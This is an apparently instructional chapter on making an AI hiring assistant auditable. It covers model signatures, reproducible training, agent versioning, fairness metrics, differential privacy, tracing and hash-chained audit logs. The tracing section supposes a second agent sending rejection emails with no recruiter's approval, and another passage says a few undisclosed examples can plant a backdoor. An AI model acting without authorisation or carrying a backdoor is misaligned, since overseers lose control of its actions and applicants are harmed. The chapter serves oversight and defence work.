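Someone who swaps a model file can usually also change the hash recorded next to it. A digital signature makes this tampering detectable. The publisher's software hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the list and recalculate the hashes. Sigstore, a common signing system described in *Sentry* (2025), ties each signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a log that others can consult.

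A model's signature gives protection only if someone checks it. The chip company NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

A successful signature check shows only that the files have not changed since someone with access to the key or login signed them. The training data may still differ from what the publisher declared, the model may discriminate or have been sabotaged before it was signed, and the test results on its model card may be invented.

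The signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, in which someone, often a third party, has rounded the weights to save memory. Rounding changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. The third party can sign the smaller file, but that signature only shows who published it. To confirm that the file was faithfully converted from the original weights, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

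In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models and found none that recorded the full software environment used for the conversion. In 148 of them, the other main ingredients were available, at least in principle. The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections and could reproduce only one using the model cards alone. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on a standard x86 processor. For recent models, the obstacle seems to be mostly missing records, which publishers could easily supply.

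The hiring company can't do any of these checks on its language model, because the supplier runs the model on its own servers and never hands over a file. The company has to rely on the version name the supplier reports. It should at least ask for a fixed, dated version, since the supplier can point a general model name at a new model at any time.

### Why the same code can produce a different model

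An auditor who doubts a provenance record could try to repeat the training by running the recorded code on the recorded data, with the same settings and seeds, and comparing the new model's hash with the original's. With ordinary settings on a GPU, the hashes may well differ even if the record is accurate.

The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers approximately and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a format that keeps about seven significant digits. The sum (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the small number is lost when the computer adds it to the large one. If the computer does the subtraction first, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ correctly gives 10⁻⁶.

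A GPU splits long sums among many processing units and, in some operations, adds their partial results in whatever order they finish. That order can change between runs on the same machine, so the totals can differ slightly. Each difference affects the next adjustment to the model's weights, and training may involve many thousands of adjustments.

Changing the hardware adds more differences. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, and that Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the library version can also affect results, because a new release may use a different algorithm for the same calculation.

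PyTorch has a deterministic mode that deals with variation on a single machine. A developer might begin a training program with these lines:

```python
random.seed(0)
numpy.random.seed(0)
torch.manual_seed(0)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
```

The first three lines fix the random numbers in Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch. The fourth turns off a feature that times several algorithms and picks the fastest, which may differ between runs. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page, the last line makes PyTorch use algorithms that always give the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. If an operation has no such algorithm, the program stops with an error.

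PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) guide explains that developers also have to seed the separate processes that load data. The option `warn_only=True` turns the error for nondeterministic operations into a warning, but some attention operations (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) will then still run nondeterministically. An auditor should therefore check that option. Even with the correct settings, PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across its own releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. The provenance record therefore needs to include the PyTorch version and the type of GPU, and the auditor needs access to both.

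Deterministic operations are often slower, according to PyTorch's documentation, which gives no figure. Qiang and colleagues measured one of the worst cases, the backward pass of attention, which calculates how to adjust the attention weights. Determinism reduced throughput by up to 37.9%, so the step took up to about 1.6 times as long. If that step were a fifth of training time, the whole run would take up to about 12% longer. The researchers recovered part of the loss by rescheduling the work, and they report that determinism slows most other operations only slightly.

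At least one leading developer has found the slowdown from deterministic training acceptable. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. A somewhat longer run hardly matters for the company's small matching model, so there is little reason to leave deterministic mode off.

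Getting identical results on different kinds of hardware takes far more compute. The company Gensyn trained the language model Open-1B with a fixed order for every sum and the same rounding conventions on every chip. It published the training data, the code and a saved copy of the model from every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. This lets auditors rule out undisclosed training data, which matters because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues report that this method takes about five times as much compute as optimised PyTorch. Partly for this reason, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B, and it does worse on benchmarks.

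Most companies don't need this level of proof. Keeping the model file and its hash matters more for them than being able to retrain the model.

### Versioning an agent as one unit

A company can change an agent's behaviour without training anything. The hiring assistant depends on its prompt, tool definitions, permissions and language model version, and different people may edit each of these. The parts also depend on one another. If a developer changes the "save a score" tool to accept scores from 0 to 10 while the prompt still asks for a score out of 100, each file will look fine by itself, but the assistant won't work properly.

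Separate version histories make it hard to work out which combination of versions was running. If the company used three versions of each of the four parts during March, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. The dates on the files narrow these down, but a prompt saved on Monday may not have gone live until Thursday.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts a solution from conventional software engineering. Each part of the agent has numbered revisions that nobody can alter, so every edit creates a new one. A release baseline, also unalterable, lists the exact revisions in one release. The scheme also records dependencies, so a change to the scoring tool can trigger a review of the prompt that relies on it. Quessadda-Vial wrote adapters that translate configurations from LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK into one common form. This would suit the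 many developers who combine frameworks, although the evidence so far comes from Quessadda-Vial's own implementation and test scenarios.

Current practice is far from this. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) studied 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories. About 10% were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories, with no record of their origin. About 58% had never been revised after they were first saved. Fewer than 1% included any limits on what the agent could do, but Madatha cautions that the program used to detect such limits was fragile. These files were for coding assistants, and companies may be more careful with a system that rejects job applicants.

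Existing tools can record some of this information. MLflow's *Version Tracking for GenAI Applications* describes a single version entry for an application's code, configuration and software dependencies, with later records of its behaviour linked to that entry. Databricks, which created MLflow, notes that MLflow links prompt versions automatically if the team keeps its prompts in MLflow's prompt registry. Permissions set elsewhere, for example in the company's email system, would probably need a manual entry.

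### A complaint in May about a ranking in March

In May, the person who submitted application 4,117 complains about how the assistant ranked it in March. The assistant scored the application 41 out of 100, and the company rejected it. The applicant had taken two years off to care for a parent and suspects that the assistant penalised the gap. Before the company can investigate, it has to identify the exact configuration that produced the score.

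| Record needed | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Log entries for application 4,117 | When the assistant scored the application, and in which release |
| Release baseline | Which revisions of all the parts belonged to that release |
| Code and library versions | How the program assembled the prompt and ran the tools |
| Prompt revision | What instructions the language model received |
| Tool definitions and permissions | What information the assistant could look up |
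| Language model version | Which of the supplier's models produced the score |
| Matching model's hash and training record | Which model estimated the fit, and what data it learned from |
| CV and vacancy text as they were in March | What the assistant had to work with |
| Test results and approval | What the company knew about the release, and who accepted it |

Suppose the company has every record except the prompt revision, because a recruitment manager edited the prompt in a web form that overwrote the old text. The manager remembers adding a line in March that told the assistant to prefer candidates without long career gaps, and removing it two weeks later, but doesn't remember the exact dates. If the company reruns the CV, it might score around 41 with the line and 60 without it. That would make the applicant's suspicion plausible, but the company still couldn't tell whether the line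 was in the prompt on the day in question.

It also can't tell who else was affected. Without the dates, it has to review all 10,000 applications from March instead of the roughly 4,500 that arrived in those two weeks.

Even with complete records, the company may not get a score of exactly 41 again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a busy server may also add numbers in a different order from a quiet one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements in which a model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on how many requests were processed together and on the number and generation of GPUs. The company would do better to run the CV 20 times under the March configuration and look at the range of scores, which it must do before the supplier retires the model. As soon as the complaint arrives, it should also exempt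 the CV from the nightly deletion job, which will otherwise delete it at the end of September if the vacancy closed at the end of March.

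## Building fairness and privacy into training code

Training code can help make the company's matching model fairer and protect the people whose CVs went into the training data. A provenance record can show how the company trained the model, but it can't do either of these things. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev, 2024) reviews the research literature for techniques that a development platform could include to make AI trustworthy. It narrows 350 articles down to 39 and identifies 34 techniques in six categories.

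| Category | Stage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy training data | Preparing data | Removing corrupted examples, rebalancing groups |
| Trustworthy model training | Training | Debiasing the model, differential privacy |
| Trustworthy model evaluation | Testing | Fairness and robustness measures |
| Trustworthy inferencing | Running the model | Monitoring inputs and outputs, emergency stops |
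| Internal and external transparency | All stages | Documentation, reporting of incidents |
| Data protection | All stages | Access control, encryption |

The review synthesizes other people's research. Singer and colleagues didn't build or test a platform, and they point out that nobody had evaluated the techniques in combination. This is a serious gap because a technique that helps with one requirement can make another harder to meet.

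### Two definitions of a fair shortlist

Suppose, for simplicity, that the company shortlists people using only its matching model, and that its 10,000 monthly applicants fall into two groups. Group A has 6,000 people, of whom 50% are qualified. Group B has 4,000 people, of whom 35% are qualified.

Under selection-rate parity, which researchers usually call demographic parity, a shortlist is fair if it contains the same share of each group. Under equal true-positive rates, or equal opportunity, it is fair if it contains the same share of the *qualified* people in each group. Writing Ŷ = 1 for "shortlisted", Y = 1 for "qualified" and G for the group, the two conditions are:

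- Selection-rate parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)
- Equal true-positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Both sound reasonable. Suppose the company shortlists 3,000 people and the model ranks every qualified person above every unqualified one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| **Equal selection rates:** shortlisted | 1,800 (30%) | 1,200 (30%) |
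| Resulting true-positive rate | 60% | 86% |
| **Equal true-positive rates:** shortlisted | 2,045 (34%) | 955 (24%) |
| Resulting true-positive rate | 68% | 68% |

If the company takes 30% of each group, a qualified person in group B has a much better chance of being selected than one in group A. If it gives qualified people in both groups the same chance, group B's selection rate is 0.70 times group A's. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

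The company could satisfy both definitions at once only by deliberately ranking group B's members inaccurately, which few people would call fair. To bring group B's true-positive rate down to 60% while still shortlisting 1,200 of its members, it would have to shortlist 360 unqualified people and reject 560 qualified ones.

Other pairs of measures conflict too. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, cite the best-known impossibility results, by Chouldechova (2017) and by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), as showing that several group measures cannot hold together in real-world conditions, even approximately. Chouldechova's result concerns imperfect models and follows from an identity. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, and precision is the share of shortlisted people who are qualified, then

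false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the model has a precision of 80% and a true-positive rate of 60% in both groups. It then shortlists 15% of the unqualified people in group A but only 8% of those in group B. Because *p*, the share of people who are qualified, differs between the groups, all three rates cannot be equal unless the model makes no mistakes or shortlists no qualified people.

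The choice between definitions depends heavily on how much one trusts the label "qualified". If it comes from managers' past ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then equal true-positive rates will carry their bias into the new shortlist. Selection-rate parity avoids this problem. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) also gives a practical reason to use it, which is that it requires no labelled data. The company can count the people it shortlisted, but it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. The objection to selection-rate parity is that, if the labels are right, it worsens some people's chances because of their group.

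A framework can calculate all of these rates correctly without settling this argument. IBM's paper on its toolkit, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), concedes that the toolkit's measures "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Kowald, Scher and colleagues reviewed 183 publications for *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (2024) and similarly concluded that requirements such as fairness call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement as well as metrics.

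### Training under a fairness constraint

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Microsoft's Fairlearn are two widely used fairness toolkits. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) studied them because earlier researchers had rated them among the most useful and best documented. To measure fairness, a developer supplies the model's decisions, the true labels and each person's group. The toolkit returns the rates for each group and the gap between them.

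The toolkits can also try to close the gap at three points. Before training, AIF360's reweighing method gives each example a weight so that group and qualification are unrelated in the weighted data. If the training data had the same proportions as the 10,000 applicants, 44% of people would be qualified and 40% would be in group B. Qualified members of group B would make up 17.6% of the data if the two were unrelated, but they make up only 14%. Each of their CVs therefore gets a weight of 17.6/14, or about 1.26, while the CV of a qualified person in group A gets 0.88.

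During training, a toolkit can treat fairness as a constraint. Both toolkits offer a method called exponentiated gradient, which trains an ordinary model, measures the gap, raises the cost of the decisions that widen it, and trains again. It repeats this until the gap is within a limit that the developer has set. In Fairlearn the code is short:

```python
fair_model = ExponentiatedGradient(
    model, constraints=DemographicParity(difference_bound=0.02))
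fair_model.fit(cvs, qualified, sensitive_features=group)
```

This code aims to keep each group's selection rate within about two percentage points of the overall rate. Replacing `DemographicParity` with `TruePositiveRateParity` switches the code to the other definition. In the example with 3,000 places and a perfect ranking, that edit would move 245 places from group B to group A, and a colleague reviewing the code could easily mistake it for a technical detail.

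The constraint applies to the training data, so the gap may be wider among new applicants. The method also produces a random mixture of several models, so the same CV can pass on one run and fail on the next. To reproduce a decision, an auditor will need the random seed used for it.

After training, a developer can adjust the model's decisions, for example by using a lower cutoff score for one group. This doesn't require access to the training process, but it requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made, and it may be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex.

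Developers find it difficult to build fairness and privacy into training code. For *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, only 204 actually used one. The others included projects that imported a library but never called it. A project may also call a library without affecting fairness. One used a Google fairness library only to convert its data to another format.

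Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' GitHub pages. They found that users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, which method to choose and how to check the result. A toolkit can even make things worse if people treat its output as a certificate. *OxonFair* (2024), which introduces a competing toolkit, warns that misuse can lead to "flawed certification" and false confidence. An auditor should therefore ask which function the developers called, on what data and why, and give no credit for simply listing a fairness library as a dependency.

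### What epsilon means

Someone with access to the matching model might infer whether a particular person's CV was in its training data, and so learn that the person had applied to the company. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting any single record's influence on the trained model.

The limit is a number called epsilon (ε). Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one more record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

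P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. At ε = 1, no outcome of training can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one person's record as without it, leaving δ aside. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy.

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can guess who was in the training data. The attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*). If ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people who were not in the data can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those who were. At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow the same attacker to identify almost everyone. Real attacks usually do much worse than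 the guarantee allows, but a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its epsilon tells readers very little about how strong its guarantee is.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes how each training step uses the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights:

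1. It picks a random batch, including each example independently with a fixed probability.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.
5. It usually divides the total by the batch size, then adjusts the weights.
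6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the step to the privacy budget, the total epsilon used so far.

Suppose *C* is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 in each direction. One unusual CV can shift the sum by at most 1, so the noise largely hides its effect. If 100 CVs shift the sum in the same direction, they can move it by up to 100, and the model still learns what they have in common.

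The company can do this with Opacus, Meta's privacy library for PyTorch:

```python
engine = PrivacyEngine()
model, optimizer, loader = engine.make_private(
    module=model, optimizer=optimizer, data_loader=loader,
    noise_multiplier=1.1, max_grad_norm=1.0)
# the usual training loop goes here
epsilon = engine.get_epsilon(delta=1e-5)
```

The `make_private` function wraps the model so that it computes a gradient for each example, changes how the loader picks batches, and replaces the optimiser with one that clips these gradients and adds noise. The last line reports the epsilon spent. Google's TensorFlow Privacy does much the same for TensorFlow, mainly through its own optimisers.

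Opacus's privacy guarantee applies to each training example, so a person who appears in several gets weaker protection. Someone who applied for five jobs may appear in five examples, which in the worst case raises their epsilon from 2 to 10. The company can fix this by combining each person's applications into one example or by limiting how many it uses. Private training also doesn't protect CVs stored elsewhere, such as in the assistant's logs.

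### The cost in accuracy

A small epsilon can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the best model trained from scratch was 56.4% accurate, while the same design reaches over 95% without privacy. The paper's own method reached 82.96%, but it protects only the photographs, not their labels. In recruitment, the label might be whether a company hired someone, which people may also want to keep private.

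Language models also lose a lot of accuracy when trained privately. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google describe a model with a billion weights that they trained privately from the start, at ε = 2. It scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and 39.09 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without privacy protection, scored 39.75 and 61.04. The researchers compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. But when they prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they found no sign that it had memorised any of them, whereas they detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

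VaultGemma's training batches averaged about 518,000 examples, enough for the shared signal to stand out from the noise. An employer with a few thousand old applications can't use batches that large, so its matching model would probably lose more accuracy at the same epsilon.

Private training can also make a model generate more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the language model GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles and then had it write its own. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of its statements were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before this training. At ε = 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing about those topics, and it made up facts instead of leaving out the ones it had missed.

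The noise may also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. A small group contributes fewer examples to each batch, so the same noise hides more of what the model could learn about its members. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses this mathematically for simple networks and finds that the noise adds an error that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. A company that uses both DP-SGD and a fairness constraint should therefore measure the gap between groups again after private training. According to the Karlsruhe review, nobody had evaluated this kind of interaction.

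### Bugs in privacy libraries

These guarantees hold only if the code is correct. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source privacy libraries by running each algorithm on two datasets that differed by one record, with the same random numbers, and looking for differences that shouldn't exist. They found 13 violations, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. In the Synthcity library, a certain setting reduced the noise to zero. In MOSTLY AI's data generator, some columns used twice the reported epsilon. They found no violation in TensorFlow Privacy.

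In Opacus, `make_private` uses the exact size of the dataset, which the guarantee treats as secret. Cebere and colleagues consider this a violation for small datasets and say the leak shrinks as the dataset grows. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the true guarantee can be significantly weaker than the reported one even for large datasets, because the usual proof leaves out the division by batch size. Their evidence for large datasets is mathematical, since limited resources restricted their attacks to small ones. Until these findings are reconciled, it seems sensible to treat the epsilon that Opacus reports as an estimate.

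Most users are unlikely to notice such faults. For *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) interviewed five developers of privacy libraries and watched 17 data analysts use two of them, OpenDP and Diffprivlib. The libraries often failed to correct the analysts' misunderstandings, especially among those with little experience of differential privacy. The analysts based their trust partly on clear documentation, ease of use and the institution behind the library, none of which would have revealed the bugs that Cebere and colleagues later found in Diffprivlib.

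### Fairness tests for language models

The company can't train its language model under a fairness constraint or with DP-SGD, because the supplier does the training. It can still measure the results. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the fairness measures used for classifiers directly to language models that give yes-or-no decisions, and gives job applicant screening as a case where comparing selection rates makes sense.

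The measures don't extend to a language model as a whole. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses, because each use has its own population, sensitive characteristics and standard for a correct answer. Removing gender from the data doesn't make a model fair either, since the model can infer gender from ordinary text. They also point out that two fair components can form an unfair system. The hiring assistant combines a matching model with a language model, so the company needs to test the assistant's final scores.

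A common test for hiring bias is to send a model two identical CVs under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. A company that corrects for one model's bias could therefore make bias worse if it keeps the same correction after switching models.

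Equal treatment is also not enough, because a model that picked people at random would pass the test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the better of two candidates. When the candidates differed by one relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 50% to 59%. Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of pairs of equally qualified software engineers, but when one engineer was better, it picked that person only 72% of the time, mostly because it again declined to choose. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but a company still has to test whether a model can both pick the better candidate and decline to choose between equal ones.

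Name-swapping can also miss some bias. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting demographic details into a CV breaks their natural links with the rest of it. Women, for example, are more likely than men to have taken time off to care for someone. Two copies of application 4,117 under different names would both contain the same two-year gap, so the assistant could penalise the gap heavily and still treat the two names equally. To find that penalty, the company would have to keep the name the same and remove the gap from one copy.

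## Recording what a running system does

Removing the career gap from application 4,117 and scoring it again would show how the assistant treats such a CV now. The company needs a log from March to find out what the assistant did with the original then. An agent framework can produce most of that log automatically, because every model output and tool call passes through its loop.

### How a framework builds a trace

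Agent frameworks have mostly borrowed their log format from the tools engineers use to follow a request through a large website. Each entry, called a span, records one timed operation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a span as having a start time, an end time, a parent and a set of labelled values. The spans from one task form a trace.

When application 4,117 arrives, the framework opens a span for the whole run and gives the trace an identifier. Before each model call it opens another span, copies the identifier into it and records the run's span as its parent. It closes the new span when the model's output arrives, then does the same for the tool that the output requested. The beginning of the trace might look like this:

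| Span | Parent | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for application 4,117 | none | 09:14:02.0 | 31.4 s |
| Model call | Run | 09:14:02.1 | 2.8 s |
| Tool: open a CV | Run | 09:14:04.9 | 0.2 s |
| Model call | Run | 09:14:05.1 | 3.1 s |
| Tool: look up the vacancy | Run | 09:14:08.2 | 0.6 s |
| Matching model's estimate | Tool: look up the vacancy | 09:14:08.3 | 0.4 s |

The last row has a different parent because the matching model runs inside the vacancy tool. An auditor can see from this that the estimate of fit came from the company's own model, not the language model. The trace has a few more spans than the 12 steps the company counts because it also covers the whole run and the work inside tools.

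Some assistants consist of several agents that pass work to one another, and each handoff can have its own span. The OpenAI Agents SDK traces handoffs along with model outputs, tool calls and automatic checks, according to documentation quoted in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). The links between spans can break when the agents run as separate programs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system whose five agents each write their own log, so its developers have to join the logs to follow one request. If each agent passed the trace identifier along with the request, the spans would link automatically.

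A fully linked trace can still omit who authorised an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different assignments of authority can leave identical traces. If the company had a second agent send its rejection emails, the span for an email might look the same whether a recruiter had approved that rejection or the first agent had acted alone. The company would need to add a field recording who authorised each rejection.

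### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs produce and send traces. Its conventions for generative AI give operations and fields common names, so that one program can read logs from several frameworks. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `execute_tool` for running a tool and `chat` for a conversational model call. Separate fields record the model the program requested and the model that answered, which can differ if the program requests a general model name instead of a dated version.

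The conventions are not finished. All of them were still labelled "Development" on 4 December 2026, which means that names can change (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). OpenTelemetry had moved them to their own repository in June, and that repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the company updated its software halfway through a six-month log, a search for the new name would miss the first three months. The company should therefore record the version of the conventions in each log entry.

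Suppliers can also use the same name for different quantities. The conventions include text the supplier cached from earlier calls in the count of input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes cached tokens but Anthropic's leaves them out. A developer who copies both numbers into the log unchanged will make a heavily cached Anthropic call look almost free.

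Some frameworks have tracing built in and others depend on add-ons, according to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that writing these add-ons and updating them when frameworks change takes substantial engineering time. It also reports that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result. Model suppliers are also adding support for tracing. In October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its platform in OpenTelemetry's format, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026).

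### Debugging traces and audit records

Developers use traces mainly to find faults and slow steps, which they can still do when a lot of the data is lost. An audit record has to be complete and protected from later changes. A company that uses its debugging traces as an audit record will probably not notice any missing or altered entries until someone complains.

Many teams keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the hiring company kept 10%, the chance that it had no trace for application 4,117 would be 90%. Some teams instead keep the traces that contain errors or unusually slow steps. That suits debugging but would discard most ordinary rejections, which are what applicants complain about. Keeping only the steps around an error is also risky, because in an agent the cause can come much earlier. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an outdated memory entry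 at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18.

Default settings also leave out information that an auditor would want. The OpenTelemetry conventions make it optional to record prompts, model outputs and the values passed to tools, and instrumentation normally omits them until a developer switches them on. This protects personal data, but the default trace for application 4,117 would show only that the assistant saved a score, not that the score was 41. A model call's span should also cover any automatic retries, so a call that succeeded after two failures may appear as a single slow success.

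A trace can be missing without anyone noticing. The agent framework in *EffGen* (2026) creates spans for runs, model calls and tool calls, but if OpenTelemetry isn't installed, the tracing code does nothing and the agent carries on. This is sensible for debugging, since a missing monitoring library shouldn't stop a working program, but it is unsuitable for an audit record. The hiring assistant should log each rejection email before sending it, and should not send it if the log write fails.

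The company can use one system for both debugging and auditing. It can copy the required fields, including the score, from the spans that the framework already produces into an audit log before the debugging tool samples and discards spans. The audit log needs stricter permissions, so that the people who run the assistant can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

### A hash chain with three entries

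Permissions don't stop an administrator with full access to the server. A hash chain makes it harder for anyone to change a log unnoticed, because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. The hash of entry *n* is

hash(*n*) = SHA-256(content of entry *n*, together with hash(*n* − 1)).

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value, such as 64 zeros. Three entries for application 4,117 might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

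| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the CV | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Saved the score 41 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | Sent the rejection email | b09a | 52fd |

Suppose that, after the complaint in May, someone changes the score in entry 2 from 41 to 61. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets e4d7 instead of b09a and knows that the entry has changed. The person who changed it could replace the stored hash with e4d7, but entry 3 would still record b09a as the previous hash, so the two would not match. To hide the edit, that person would have to recalculate the hashes in entry 3 and every later entry.

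Recomputing the chain is easy, because the calculation uses no secret and an ordinary laptop could redo several hundred thousand entries in a minute or so. The new chain would pass every check, although its last hash would be different, say 91c3. A chain that only the company holds therefore catches accidental damage, careless edits and edits by people who can't rewrite the rest of the file, but it offers little protection against deliberate changes by the company itself.

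### Witnesses, timestamps and missing events

The remedy is to give someone outside the company a small piece of information that the company can't later change. *halo-record*, an open-source Python package for logging what agents do, sends an outside witness only the number of records and the latest hash. After the email to application 4,117, the witness would hold "3 entries, 52fd". A rewritten chain ending in 91c3 would not match. Neither would a chain from which someone had deleted the last entry, even though the two remaining entries would be consistent with each other.

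The company can still rewrite anything it has added since its last report to the witness. The hiring assistant makes about 4,000 entries a day, so the company could rewrite up to 4,000 entries if it reports daily, or about 170 if it reports hourly. The witness also has to be someone the doubters trust, such as an outside auditor or a body representing employees.

Alternatively, a timestamping service can sign the latest hash together with the date, which shows that the chain existed by that date. This works less well against a company that prepares two versions of the chain, has both stamped, and later shows the auditor the more flattering one. A witness who keeps a list of all the reports from one log would notice the conflict.

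Brian Kuan's *halo-record* comes with adapters for LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans, and it marks each record with its source. The documentation concedes that an operator could delete a bad day from the record and reseal the chain. The same operator could just as easily change a score, so the documentation's description of the result as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit" is too strong for a chain without a witness. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Kuan said in August that adoption was at an early stage and that most users were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

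Developers may eventually have a common format for such logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The format combines a hash chain with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome, and adds optional digital signatures. With signatures, an intruder on the server who lacks the signing key can't alter entries and recompute the chain to match, though the key's owner still can. The document is one person's draft, revised in August 2026, and has no official standing.

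None of these methods can reveal an event that the assistant never recorded, because the chain has no gap where the entry should have been and the witness has nothing to compare. The best check is another system's records. If the company's email server shows 7,000 rejection emails in March and the assistant's log shows 6,980, 20 emails went out unrecorded. The supplier's bill for model calls can be used the same way. A hash chain also protects entries that are false or useless, such as a model version recorded as "latest".

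### Six months of logs and the duty to delete

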